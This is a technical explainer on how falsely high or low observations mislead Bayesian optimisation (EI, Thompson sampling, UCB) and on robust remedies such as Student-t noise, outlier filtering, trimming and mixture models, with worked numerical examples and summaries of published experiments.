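LogEI, from the 2023 paper by Ament and colleagues, is the logarithm of EI, computed so that very small values do not round to zero. The logarithm is an increasing function, so in exact arithmetic LogEI and EI have their maximum at the same input and choose the same evaluations.

Software can find that maximum more easily with LogEI than with EI. Optimisers usually search for it by following gradients from several starting points, which fails where EI and its gradient are numerically zero. At the false low, for example, z is about −40 and the normal density is around 10⁻³⁴⁶, too small for standard double-precision arithmetic, so EI is computed as exactly zero. LogEI is about −807 there and still has a usable gradient nearby.

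Ament and colleagues prove that vanishing values become more common as the incumbent approaches the true maximum and the surrogate's uncertainty shrinks. Their theorem assumes that the incumbent does not exceed the maximum. A falsely high observation can break that assumption, and it makes z more negative everywhere, so the numerical problem should get worse. LogEI fixes the numerical problem, but it also finds the wrong candidate more reliably when the surrogate or incumbent is wrong. The paper's logarithmic versions of noisy EI have the same limitation.

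"LogEI" has two meanings. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) notes that in SMAC3, another optimisation package, it traditionally means EI for a GP fitted to the logarithm of the objective. In BoTorch and Optuna it means the logarithm of EI. The SMAC3 version changes the data that the surrogate is fitted to, so it can respond differently to an outlier.

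### The final recommendation

A falsely high observation can make the optimiser recommend a poor setting at the end of a run, even after a good search. Suppose the search has found a setting with a true value of 2 and recorded it correctly. The setting with the false reading of 3 still has the highest recorded value, so an optimiser that recommends the setting with the best record will choose one whose true value is 0.2.

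This can happen often even at low contamination rates. If each evaluation has a 2% chance of producing a false high above every real value, the highest of 100 recorded values has an 87% chance of being false. A false low is less dangerous at this stage because, although it may hide the best setting, the optimiser can still return the next best one found.

Recommending the evaluated setting with the highest posterior mean is safer, but it depends on the surrogate having recovered from the outlier. Without neighbours, the false high has a posterior mean of 2.97, compared with 1.98 for the good setting. The two correct neighbours from the earlier example lower it to 2.48, and the optimiser would still recommend it. A single correct re-evaluation in place of those neighbours would lower it to 1.59, and the optimiser would recommend the good setting. Letham and colleagues mention another common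 rule, which ranks settings by a quantile of the prediction. Using a cautious lower quantile doesn't help much here, because the surrogate assigns the same uncertainty to the false value as to a correct one.

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues suggest that guaranteeing the correct recommendation may require detecting false highs perfectly. Their experiments included only false lows, so they do not address this problem.

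Corruption also affects how researchers should measure success. The example gives three different scores for the same run:

- The best recorded value is 3.
- The best true value among the evaluated settings is 2.
- The true value of the recommended setting is 0.2, if the optimiser returns the best record.

An optimiser that collects more false highs appears to do better on the first score. Ordinary noise can have this effect too. In a small example by Li and Luo, the best recorded value in one run reached 0.968, although the function's true maximum is about 0.929. Simulation studies can avoid the problem by plotting the true objective, which is known, instead of the recorded values.

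The second score measures whether the search reached a good setting, but only the third measures whether a user would receive it. *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates*, a September 2026 paper, uses the best recorded value both as EI's incumbent and to choose the final setting, but its plots show the best true value reached. Those plots could look good even if the algorithm returned a setting whose recorded value was corrupted. Letham and colleagues also plotted the true value of the setting their model identified as best, which does test the recommendation.

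Outside simulations, nobody knows the true value, so practitioners can instead re-evaluate the leading settings before choosing one. This exposes a typing error or a random sensor fault, but not a fault that recurs at the same setting.

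## How do outliers mislead Thompson sampling?

Thompson sampling (TS) evaluates the objective at the peak of a random function drawn from the surrogate. A corrupted observation shifts every such function by the same amount, so the randomness gives little protection. If the corrupted value is too high, TS keeps evaluating nearby, and the correct results bring the surrogate back down. The error may last for the whole search if the value is too low, because TS then avoids the area around it.

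### How a draw is made

Software draws values of the function at a finite set of candidate inputs, since it cannot draw them at infinitely many, and evaluates the objective at the candidate with the highest drawn value. *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Fan and Pleiss, 2026) describes the usual method, which multiplies a list of independent standard normal numbers by a square root of the posterior covariance matrix and then adds the posterior mean. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so the practical limit is about 10,000.

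*Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes an equivalent method that makes the effect of an error easier to see:

1. Draw a function g from the prior, ignoring the data.
2. Simulate a noisy recording of g at each evaluated input.
3. Subtract the simulated recordings from the real ones.
4. Use the kernel to spread these differences to other inputs, and add the result to g.

With a prior mean of zero, *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) writes the resulting draw as

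f̃(x) = g(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ [y − (**g** + **ε**)]

where **g** lists the values of g at the evaluated inputs and **ε** the simulated noise. The recorded values y enter only in the last term, and their coefficients are the same for every g and **ε**. An error c in one of them therefore changes every draw at x by W(x, x_c) · c, exactly as it changes the posterior mean.

Suppose the surrogate from the earlier examples has only one recorded value, 3. At that input, one prior draw might have a value of −0.4 and simulated noise of 0.1, which gives a simulated recording of −0.3. Another might have a value of 1.2 and noise of −0.05, which gives 1.15. After the update, the two draws are 2.87 and 3.03 at that input. If the recorded value had been 0.2, both would be 2.77 lower.

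### After a false high

In the example from the previous section, one setting has a correctly recorded value of 1, and another has a true value of 0.2 but a recorded value of 3. Draws at the corrupted setting have a mean of 2.97 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while draws at an unexplored setting have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The draw at the unexplored setting is higher than the draw at the corrupted one only 0.16% of the time, compared with 42% if the 0.2 had been recorded correctly.

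A large search space improves these odds. With 100 unexplored inputs far enough apart to be independent, at least one beats the corrupted setting in about 14% of draws, rising to about 77% with 1,000 inputs. But in a space that large, TS would spend most of its evaluations exploring anyway, and almost none on a setting with a correct value of 1.

Suppose TS repeats the corrupted setting and gets a correct 0.2 each time. The table shows how quickly the error fades.

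| Correct repeats | Posterior mean there | Draws in which it beats the setting with value 1 | Draws in which one unexplored input beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | almost 100% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1.59 | almost 100% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 89% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2% | 22% |

Three repeats bring the mean below 1, and after a fourth the false high hardly competes with the good setting.

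TS will rarely repeat the setting exactly, though. Each draw has a random slope at the corrupted input, so its peak is typically about a third of a length-scale away, and evaluations there correct the error less efficiently than a repeat would. After the two correct neighbours in the EI example, the surrogate's highest prediction was still 2.62, and an unexplored input exceeds that in fewer than 1% of draws. Even after one more correct evaluation at that peak, TS would probably need another one or two. Correcting the error then takes four or five evaluations with one input, and probably more with several.

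The cost also grows with the size of the error. If the true value is f and the recorded value is y_c, the posterior mean after n correct repeats is roughly

f + (y_c − f) / (n + 1)

It takes three repeats to bring the estimate from a false high of 3 below a competing value of 1, but 37 repeats if the false high is 30. Correcting a large enough error could use up the entire evaluation budget.

These figures assume fixed hyperparameters and no further corruption. If refitting raised the noise variance from 0.01 to 1, an unexplored input would immediately beat the false high in 11% of draws, but correct evaluations would lose influence too. At a contamination rate of 10%, there is also a 27% chance that at least one of three repeats is wrong. If the fault recurs at that setting, as when a script always scores one type of network on its training data, each repeat reduces the surrogate's variance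 around the false value, and TS never stops selecting that setting.

### After a false low

In the earlier example of a false low, a setting with a true value of 2 is recorded as −3. One length-scale away, a draw has about a 0.02% chance of exceeding 1. That chance would have been about 60% with the correct value, and it is 16% at an unexplored input. TS evaluates an input only if it is the highest point of the draw, so exceeding 1 at an input is necessary but not sufficient for TS to evaluate it.

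At that rate, a draw exceeds 1 at this input about once in 4,500 evaluations, far more than most searches can run. At the corrupted setting itself, the probability is effectively zero, because 1 is about forty standard deviations above the mean. TS could still approach from the edges of the suppressed region. Two length-scales away, the probability is 8%, about half the probability at an unexplored input. But evaluations there would give the surrogate little information about the corrupted setting, and a false low stays harmful until evaluations come close to it.

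Refitting the hyperparameters may help here too. With a noise variance of 1, the probability one length-scale away rises to 1.7%, which is still about a tenth of the probability at an unexplored input with the original hyperparameters.

### The same asymmetry in bandits

Statisticians have studied this asymmetry in bandit problems where a result for one option reveals nothing about the others. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that if an algorithm favours options with good results, the average recorded for each option tends to be too low. They extend the result to TS.

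One of their examples has two options that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The learner tries each option once, then chooses the one with the higher result for a third trial, picking the first option if they tie. Suppose each option gives 1 half the time. If the first option starts with a 1, it gets another trial, which lowers its mean to 0.75 on average. If it starts with a 0 and the other option gives 1, it gets no second trial and its mean stays at 0. Over all cases, the first option's recorded mean averages 0.4375, although its true mean is 0.5.

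*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that this downward bias arises whenever raising an option's results makes the algorithm choose it more often. Both UCB and TS meet this condition when rewards are normal. The paper also shows that picking the option with the highest mean at the end creates an upward bias. An option with a false high that TS has not yet corrected can therefore still be the final recommendation.

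Both papers study ordinary noise, but the same mechanism appears with deliberate corruption. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, simulated five options with rewards between 0 and 1 over 5,000 rounds. An attacker could change the rewards by a total of 25, an average of 0.005 per round. Under two kinds of attack, ordinary TS and UCB rarely chose the best option. The attacker saw every choice before altering the reward, so random sensor faults should do less harm.

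Their defence uses the asymmetry. They add C̄ / (k + 1) to the mean of an option that the learner has tried k times, where C̄ is an upper limit on the total corruption. This makes every option look too good at first, so that no attack within the limit can make the best one look too bad. The learner then tries the overrated options, and each trial shrinks the bonus of the option tried. With this bonus, regret grew only slowly after the first few rounds. However, a single large typing error could exceed C̄ and defeat the defence.

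### How TS compares with EI and UCB

EI, TS and UCB all initially steer the search towards a false high. With β = 2, for example, UCB scores the corrupted setting at 3.17 and an unexplored input at 2. EI with the best recorded value as its incumbent soon leaves the false peak, but the incumbent stays at 3. TS stays longer, but it has no incumbent, so the error no longer affects its choices once the surrogate has recovered. UCB also has no incumbent and recovers in the same way.

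A false low is a problem for all three rules. One length-scale away from the false low, UCB with β = 2 gives a score of −0.21, so it will never evaluate there while a setting with a known value of 1 is available. In theoretical versions of UCB, β grows during the search, and Ezzerg and colleagues note that β² typically grows with the logarithm of the number of evaluations t. Here β would have to reach about 3.5 before UCB would evaluate that point, which takes about 480 evaluations if β² = 2 ln t.

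| Rule | Lasting effect of a false high after the surrogate recovers | When the rule can return to within one length-scale of the false low |
|---|---|---|
| EI, best recorded value | Incumbent stays at 3 | When EI everywhere else is below about 0.00004 |
| UCB, β fixed at 2 | None | Never, while a known value of 1 is available |
| UCB, growing β | None | When β passes about 3.5 |
| TS | None | At random, at most about once in 4,500 draws |

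Several less extreme errors can also mislead UCB. In an illustration from *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), an adversary lowers observations near the optimum by a third of the objective's maximum, with the reductions totalling at most 3.5. UCB abandons the best region early and keeps sampling a worse one.

In software for high-dimensional problems, Thompson sampling (TS) can lose the advantage of having no incumbent. Fan and Pleiss describe a widely used method that generates candidates by changing about 20 randomly chosen coordinates of the incumbent, so with 100 inputs, a typical candidate keeps about 80 of the incumbent's coordinates. Their text defines the incumbent by the posterior mean, but their algorithm listing uses the best recorded value. If the best recorded value is used, a false high would restrict which points TS can choose even after the surrogate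 has recovered.

### Batches

TS is popular for running many evaluations in parallel, because independent draws usually peak at different inputs. *Parallel and Distributed Thompson Sampling for Large-scale Accelerated Exploration of Chemical Space* (2017) developed this parallel use for batches too large for methods that must choose points one at a time.

Variety among the draws in a batch does not protect against a corrupted observation, because all the draws come from the same surrogate. If TS chooses between the false high and one unexplored input, a batch of 100 draws sends an average of 0.16 evaluations to the unexplored input. Nearly all the others go to the false peak, although about three would be enough to correct it. For the false low, there is about a 2% chance that any of the 100 draws exceeds 1 at the input one length-scale away.

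*Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (2017) updates the surrogate whenever one worker finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. This may not help much, because if all evaluations take equally long, every worker will finish its current job and draw from the corrupted surrogate before the first correct result from the false peak arrives.

Some other batch methods fill in provisional results for evaluations that are still running. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), which introduced TuRBO, points out that independent TS draws are equivalent to filling in values sampled from the surrogate. Near a false high, those values would also be close to 3.

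### Drawing from a flatter posterior

TS can be made to explore more by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which gives a fractional, or tempered, posterior. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) analysed this for bandits. Theorists had already been inflating the variance of TS draws in their proofs, and *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) presents the fractional posterior as an explanation of that practice, not a new procedure.

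For GPs, the effect depends on whether the prior changes. In *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) widen the prior as well as the noise, which leaves the posterior mean unchanged and divides the whole covariance by α. Li and Luo, who study EI and related rules instead of TS, keep the prior and divide only the noise variance by α. The table applies both versions to TS in the shared example, with α = 0.1.

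| Share of draws in which… | Standard posterior | Noise variance × 10 | Whole covariance × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unexplored input beats the false high | 0.16% | 0.45% | 17% |
| an input one length-scale from the false low exceeds 1 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 13% |
| an unexplored input beats the correct value of 1 | 16% | 19% | 38% |

Increasing only the noise variance barely helps, because a single observation still dominates its neighbourhood. Inflating the whole covariance gives TS a realistic chance of returning to the area around the false low. But it also makes TS rely less on correct results, as the last row shows, and in a large space TS could become little better than random search. The false high still falls below 1 only after three correct repeats, because this version does not change the mean. Roy and colleagues assume normal noise with a known variance, so their guarantees do not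 cover corrupted observations.

### Direct tests

Few studies have tested TS with corrupted observations in GP optimisation. Sinaga and colleagues did so on three tasks with 6, 12 and 60 inputs, running each method 20 times. Each evaluation had a 25% chance of being falsely raised by one to two standard deviations of the objective. Robust and ordinary surrogates performed about equally well under TS, as would be expected if TS corrects moderate false highs by itself. However, the comparison included no TS runs without outliers, so we can't tell how much harm the outliers did. It also included no false lows, which the calculations above suggest are the greater danger for TS.

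## Can the optimiser detect corrupted values and leave them out?

An optimiser can detect a corrupted value when other evaluations contradict it. Some methods keep every value but assume noise with occasional large errors, so a contradicted value loses most of its influence. Others remove suspicious values before fitting an ordinary Gaussian process (GP), which worked better in tests by Martinez-Cantin and colleagues. Both approaches usually need correct evaluations near the error, but a search that avoids the area around a falsely low value may never collect them.

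### Student-t noise

The most common heavy-tailed alternative to normal noise is the Student-t distribution, which Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari (2011), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood*, write as

p(y | f) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / [Γ(ν/2) √(νπ) σ] × [1 + (y − f)² / (νσ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

Here f is the true value at the input, and σ sets the scale of typical errors. The degrees of freedom ν control the tails. A small ν allows frequent large errors, and a very large ν makes the noise almost normally distributed. The gamma functions Γ only make the probabilities add up to one. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues pass on the advice to keep ν at 4 or more.

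Equivalently, the model gives each observation normal noise with its own unknown variance, drawn from a distribution that produces mostly ordinary variances and a few very large ones. A value far from its neighbours probably has a large variance, so the model gives it little weight.

The slope of the log-density shows how hard an observation pulls the function towards itself. With normal noise the pull is (y − f)/σ², which grows without limit. With Student-t noise it is

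(ν + 1)(y − f) / [νσ² + (y − f)²]

For σ = 0.1 and ν = 4, this pull peaks at 12.5 when the gap is 0.2 and falls to 1 when the gap is 5. Under normal noise with the same σ, a gap of 5 gives a pull of 500.

The next table shows the results of both models on the earlier example, where the objective is 0 and there is a clean value of 0 half a length-scale to each side of the corrupted input. The neighbours keep normal noise, and the Student-t column gives the most probable value of f at the corrupted input.

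| Recorded value | Prediction with normal noise | Prediction with Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 39 | 0.004 |

Student-t noise almost removes the effect of large errors, but an error of 0.3 has the same effect as before. This noise model therefore suits typing errors better than training runs that stopped slightly too early.

It also fails for an isolated error. Suppose the false high of 3 has no neighbours. It could be a function value three prior standard deviations above the mean, or a measurement error thirty times the usual scale. Under the surrogate, the first is far more probable, so the prediction is 2.98, compared with 2.97 under normal noise. With these settings, an isolated value has to be nearly six prior standard deviations from the mean before measurement error becomes the more probable explanation.

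Jylänki and colleagues cite a general result from 1979 that the Student-t distribution can reject up to m outliers if there are at least 2m observations in total. In GP regression, this condition applies locally, to observations whose inputs are close enough to inform one another. A falsely low value may therefore go unrejected, because the search avoids the area around it and collects few observations nearby.

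### Approximating the posterior

With Student-t noise the posterior is no longer normal, and the exact formulas for its mean and variance no longer apply. Software has several ways to approximate it:

- The Laplace approximation finds the most probable function values and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point.
- Variational methods search a family of simpler distributions for one close to the posterior. A common version treats the function values and the noise variances as independent, which makes it overconfident.
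- Expectation propagation replaces each observation's likelihood with a normal curve, and adjusts these curves until the means and variances match.

The choice of approximation matters most when observations conflict. If the same setting has returned 1 and −1, the Student-t posterior has two peaks, one near each value, because either could be the error. Jylänki and colleagues built a similar case with two conflicting observations in an otherwise empty region. A long simulation of the posterior found both peaks. The Laplace and variational approximations covered only one peak, while expectation propagation spanned both.

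Expectation propagation was also the most accurate method on a housing dataset, but its standard version can fail to converge with Student-t noise, so the researchers developed a slower, safer version. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tried it inside Bayesian optimisation. In many iterations it reached a wrong solution or none, and they suspect the small amount of data was the cause. The Laplace approximation was stable, so they used it instead.

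A Student-t surrogate's uncertainty depends on the recorded values, unlike a standard GP's. Under the Laplace approximation, a value within σ√ν of the fitted function reduces the uncertainty, and a value further away increases it. The increase is greatest at σ√(3ν) and fades beyond that. In the example these distances are 0.2 and 0.35, so moderate outliers raise the uncertainty more than extreme ones do.

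### Student-t processes

A Student-t process has a similar name but puts the heavy tail on the whole function instead of on each measurement. *The Elliptical Processes* (2020) describes it as a mixture of GPs with different overall scales. Its exact formulas would no longer hold if independent noise were added, so the usual version includes the noise in the kernel. The errors are then uncorrelated but still dependent because they share the random scale, so if one is unusually large, the others probably are too.

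A Student-t process applies one random scale to all the values, so it poorly describes a single typing error among correct ones. The shared scale multiplies K + σ²I and kₓ equally, so it cancels from the formula for the posterior mean. With fixed hyperparameters, a falsely high value shifts the mean exactly as much as in a standard GP. The variance does change, though. With ν = 10 and a single recorded value of 5, the standard deviation almost doubles everywhere. Only refitting the hyperparameters can protect the mean.

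### The q-exponential surrogate

The September 2026 paper *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* also changes the surrogate's predictions instead of its noise model. It keeps the GP formulas for μ(x) and s(x) but replaces the normal distribution around μ(x) with one whose tails depend on a parameter q. At q = 2 the distribution is normal, and smaller values give heavier tails. The cumulative distribution function of the standardised prediction is

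F_q(z) = Φ(sgn(z) |z|^(q/2))

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. Expected improvement (EI) still has a closed form:

EI_q(x) = s(x) [d F_q(d) + M_q(|d|)], with d = (μ(x) − f⁺) / s(x)

M_q(a) = (2^(1/q − 1) / √π) Γ(½ + 1/q, a^q / 2)

The two-argument Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can compute. At q = 2 the formula reduces to ordinary EI.

Heavier tails make the search less sensitive to an error. In the earlier example of a false high, a candidate beside the false peak had about 160 times the EI of an unexplored input. With q = 1, the ratio is about two, because the best candidate near the peak has an EI of 0.145 and an unexplored input has 0.071. One length-scale from the false low, EI is about a sixth of its value at an unexplored input, compared with 1/1,900 under normal predictions.

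However, the mean and the incumbent are as wrong as before, and the search also relies less on correct values. Refitting improves because the method chooses its hyperparameters with the q-exponential density. A value of 5 between two clean neighbours of 0 incurs a main penalty of 269 under the normal density but only about 12 at q = 1, which puts less pressure on the length-scale to distort.

The paper's experiments use two tuning problems from signal processing. One has four inputs and tunes a beamformer, which combines antenna signals to favour one direction. The other has three inputs and tunes an adaptive filter, which adjusts itself to match an unknown system. Each search used 5 initial points and 100 further evaluations, and was repeated with 10 random seeds. The table gives the mean best true value reached, in decibels.

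| Method | Beamformer, clean | Beamformer, corrupted | Adaptive filter, clean | Adaptive filter, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP, EI | 7.73 | 7.00 | 30.5 | 14.2 |
| Student-t process, EI | 7.71 | 6.87 | 30.2 | 13.6 |
| Truncated observations, UCB | 7.79 | 7.28 | 30.3 | 14.7 |
| q-exponential, EI, q = 1.5 | 7.80 | 7.99 | 30.5 | 15.8 |
| q-exponential, EI, q = 1 | 7.92 | 7.80 | 30.4 | 15.4 |
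| q-exponential, EI, q = 0.5 | 7.68 | 7.22 | 29.9 | 14.3 |

The paper recommends q = 1.5 as a default. At that setting the surrogate lost no performance on clean data, and under corruption it beat the best alternative by a statistically significant margin on both problems. On the second problem, the gain was small compared with the damage from corruption, which took about half of every method's clean score. On the beamformer, q = 1.5 did slightly better with corruption than without, which suggests that ten seeds leave a lot of random variation. The Student-t process did slightly worse than the standard GP in both corrupted tests, as expected from its unprotected mean. The comparison did not include Student-t noise or a filter that removes outliers.

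### Filtering with a Student-t model

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues use Student-t noise only to find the outliers, and leave the choice of the next input to an ordinary GP. Their filter works as follows:

1. Run ordinary Bayesian optimisation for 10 iterations after the initial design, so that there are enough data to estimate the hyperparameters.
2. Fit a GP with Student-t noise to all recorded values.
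3. Flag each value that lies in the upper or lower tail of the model's prediction at its input. The tail probability α is 0.05.
4. If more than half of the values are flagged, assume that the filter has failed and keep them all.
5. Fit an ordinary GP to the values that remain, and choose the next input by EI.
6. Put the flagged values back, and classify everything again at the next filtering step, two iterations later.

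The half-way limit in step 4 comes from the rule about m outliers among 2m observations. Reclassification lets later evaluations correct earlier mistakes. Sometimes a flagged value turns out to fit the model, but more often the filter catches an outlier it had missed.

With the filter running, the Student-t model at first accepts the false high of 3 because no other observations are nearby, and EI places the next evaluation beside it. That evaluation returns 0.2. The model must now treat one of the two values as an error, and it is much more likely to reject the 3 than the 0.2. An ordinary GP wasted two evaluations on this false peak, so the filter saves only one, but rejecting the 3 also returns the incumbent to 1.

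The published algorithm filters the data only at every second iteration. The iterations in between use all the data, so half the evaluations are still chosen using a surrogate that includes the suspected errors. Filtering less often saves computing time and helps avoid repeated evaluations of the same input. If the filter wrongly removes the newest value, the surrogate returns to its previous state and EI will probably select that input again. The researchers report that other schedules gave broadly similar results. In their earlier workshop paper, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues suggest waiting until 20% to 30% of the budget has been used before the first filtering step.

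A threshold of 5% in each tail is aggressive. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated and did not depend on the value under test, the filter would flag about 10% of correct values. The actual share should be lower because each value influences its own prediction. A threshold of 1% produced fewer false alarms, but 5% worked better. The researchers attribute this to the filter never removing a value permanently.

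### How well the filter worked

The tests compared the filter with a standard GP, a GP with Student-t noise and, on the benchmark functions, a Student-t process. The two Student-t methods keep all the data. The researchers averaged 20 runs in most tests and 30 for robot walking.

| Test | Inputs | Contamination rate | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth functions | 8 | 10%, 20% | Close to a search without outliers |
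| Robot walking | 6 | 10%, 20% | Slightly better than a clean standard search at 10%, roughly equal at 20% |
| Image model | 4 | 0%, 10%, 20% | Better than a standard search at 0%, weaker at 20% |
| Housing-price network | 4 | 10% | Faster progress than a standard search without injected outliers |

A further test used a robot pushing task with three or four inputs and 20 goal positions. Goals placed just out of reach produced the outliers. The paper plots the results but draws no separate conclusion from them.

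The random functions came from two kinds of GP, one with the same kernel as the surrogate and one with a different kernel, to check that the filter did not depend on a perfect match. The outliers were false lows between one and two units below the prior mean. Roughly the worst 15% of such a function's true values fall in that range, so a rule that ignored the inputs could not have separated the outliers from ordinary poor results. The standard search got stuck, while the search with the filter performed almost as well as one with no outliers.

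Both models that kept all the data did worse than the filter, and neither was consistently better than the other. One possible explanation is overconfidence, since EI needs realistic uncertainty to balance exploration against exploitation. In a one-dimensional illustration, the Student-t model's lower bound was about −2 in a region with few data, while the lower bound of the ordinary GP fitted after filtering was about −4. However, the comparison used the Laplace approximation throughout, so either the noise model or the approximation could be responsible.

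The gains without injected outliers may come from removing natural outliers or from removing correct values that a single GP fitted badly. When the researchers trained the image model with 20% injected outliers, performance dropped. They suggest that injected and natural outliers together came close to the limit of what the filter can reject.

These results are encouraging for false lows in problems with up to eight inputs, but the filter gave weak results in a later test with 36 inputs, where close neighbours are rare.

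### Winsorising and trimming

Winsorising is a simpler method that needs no special noise model. It replaces every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. If the best correct value is 1 and a false high of 3 arrives, a cap of 1 stops the incumbent from rising, but the surrogate is still fitted to a value of 1 where the true value is 0.2. The same cap would hide a real improvement from 1 to 2. Limiting low values is safer in a maximisation problem because the search doesn't need precise values for poor settings, but a good setting with a false low value will still look poor.

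A related method in the q-exponential tests truncates observations and then applies the upper confidence bound (UCB). Under corruption, it beat UCB without truncation by 0.3 decibels on the beamformer and 0.8 decibels on the adaptive filter.

Trimming removes values instead of capping them. Ezzerg and colleagues count trimming techniques from robust regression among the main approaches to robust Bayesian optimisation. A one-off version fits a GP and drops the values with the largest residuals, but the outliers have already distorted that fit. Several outliers can hide one another (masking) or make correct values look wrong (swamping).

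Li, Li and Shao (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression Based on Iterative Trimming*, reduce this problem by trimming gradually:

1. Fit an ordinary GP to all the data, and divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation.
2. Refit to the 83% of observations with the smallest residuals, then to the best 67%, and then twice to the best 50%. Each selection starts from the full dataset, so a value dropped too early can return.
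3. Correct for the fact that the best half of the data understates the real spread. If the clean noise is normal, it does so by a factor of 2.65.
4. Bring back all values within 2.24 corrected standard deviations of the prediction, and fit the final GP.

The next table shows the root-mean-square error on a standard one-input test function. The clean noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each result is an average over 50 datasets of 100 observations each.

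| Outliers | Standard GP | Student-t noise | Iterative trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| 15%, both directions | 0.11 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 15%, mostly upwards | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 45%, both directions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.080 |

Trimming was the most accurate method at contamination rates of 15% or more, but it increased the error by about 30% when there were no outliers. It took about 0.35 seconds per fit, compared with up to 4.9 seconds for the Student-t model. With 500 observations, it beat the Student-t model at every contamination rate in the table.

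Li and colleagues did not test optimisation, which is harder for two reasons. A search may have only 20 or 30 observations, so a fit to the best half would use 10 or 15. The method also failed on some datasets where outliers outnumbered correct values locally, mostly near the edges of the input range, and searches often evaluate points there because the surrogate is uncertain.

Least trimmed squares, a classical relative of this method, selects the subset of a given size with the smallest squared residuals. A trimmed likelihood instead chooses the subset and the model's parameters together to maximise the log-likelihood of the retained data. Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical, since there are 4,060 ways to drop 3 observations out of 30 but about 155 million ways to drop 15. A flexible enough GP can also pass through every point, leaving no residuals to compare. Li and colleagues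 suggest that the posterior probability might be a better criterion, but leave the idea for future work.

### Mixture models

Trimming makes an all-or-nothing decision about each value. Relevance pursuit, by Ament and colleagues, instead gives suspicious observations extra noise variance, while a mixture model estimates the probability that each value is corrupted. Neiswanger and colleagues write their mixture as

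y ~ w_s M_s + w_c M_c

M_s models the real system, such as a GP with normal noise, and M_c models the faulty process. The weights w_s and w_c are the probabilities that an observation comes from each source, and they can vary with the input. Faulty values don't have to centre on f, so M_c can represent a timeout that always returns the same low score.

Suppose 10% of evaluations are faulty and return a random number between −5 and 5. Suppose also that a point lies between two clean values of 0, each half a length-scale away. A value of 0.5 recorded at that point has an 8% probability of being corrupted. The probability rises to 54% for a value of 0.7 and 99.7% for a value of 1.

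This mixture can also discount a value that has no neighbours. It gives an isolated reading of 3 a 71% probability of being corrupted, whether or not the reading is real, and the predicted mean at that input falls from 2.97 to 0.87. It discounts a false low of −3 by the same amount, which makes the search less likely to avoid the surrounding area. These figures depend on knowing roughly how often faults occur and what values they produce.

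Neiswanger and colleagues tested their mixture on a synthetic function, with false lows drawn from the function's own range. They ran four acquisition rules, including EI, UCB and Thompson sampling, with 10 trials each. At 1% contamination, both the standard GP and the mixture came close to the optimum, but at 33% only the mixture did. They did not test the rates in between, where the choice of method is less obvious. The mixture also has no closed-form posterior, so each step needs sampling or another approximation.

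### A test in protein design

In *ODBO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied the Student-t filter to protein design. Their main dataset contains the measured fitness of 149,361 variants of the protein GB1, changed at four positions. They ran every search 10 times, starting from 40 variants and using EI to choose 50 more to evaluate.

Two steps of the method are described in terms of outliers, but only the second deals with wrong measurements. The first uses a classifier to remove variants with low predicted fitness before the search begins. The second is the filter, which temporarily removes measurements that the surrogate cannot explain.

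Most of the improvement came from the classifier. It raised the average best fitness of an ordinary search from 6.40 to 8.23, and adding the filter raised it to 8.38. With the trust-region method TuRBO, the classifier raised the average from 6.57 to 8.03. Adding the filter raised it to 8.76, because all 10 runs found the variant with the highest fitness in the dataset.

The smaller of the filter's two gains, 0.15, is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation about 1). Cheng and colleagues injected no errors, so nobody knows how many of the removed measurements were wrong. They also scored each search by the fitness recorded in the dataset, so finding the highest value, 8.76, would count as a success even if that measurement were falsely high.

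### When a filter discards a real discovery

A filter that flags values far from the surrogate's predictions can also flag real improvements, because a search succeeds by finding values better than predicted. In the GB1 data, the average fitness is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the best variant is about 22 standard deviations above the average. A filter that ignored the inputs would discard that variant.

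Comparing a value with those at similar settings helps only if the objective is as smooth as the kernel assumes. Suppose two settings one length-scale apart both score 0. Halfway between them, the leave-one-out prediction for a new recorded value is 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. A 5% threshold would flag anything above 0.35, including a real but narrow peak of 1. A good result can also be flagged when most nearby settings fail, for example when one neural network trains well in a region where several others crash. Early in a search, too few data may also lead to a length-scale that is too long, which makes real peaks look like corrupted values.

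The danger is much smaller if the removal is temporary. After the filter removes a real discovery, EI tends to return to the same input or somewhere close to it, and a second good result there supports the first, which permanent deletion would have lost. For example, after one recorded value of 2, the model predicts 1.98 for a repeat at the same setting, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A second 2 fits this prediction easily, so both values stay.

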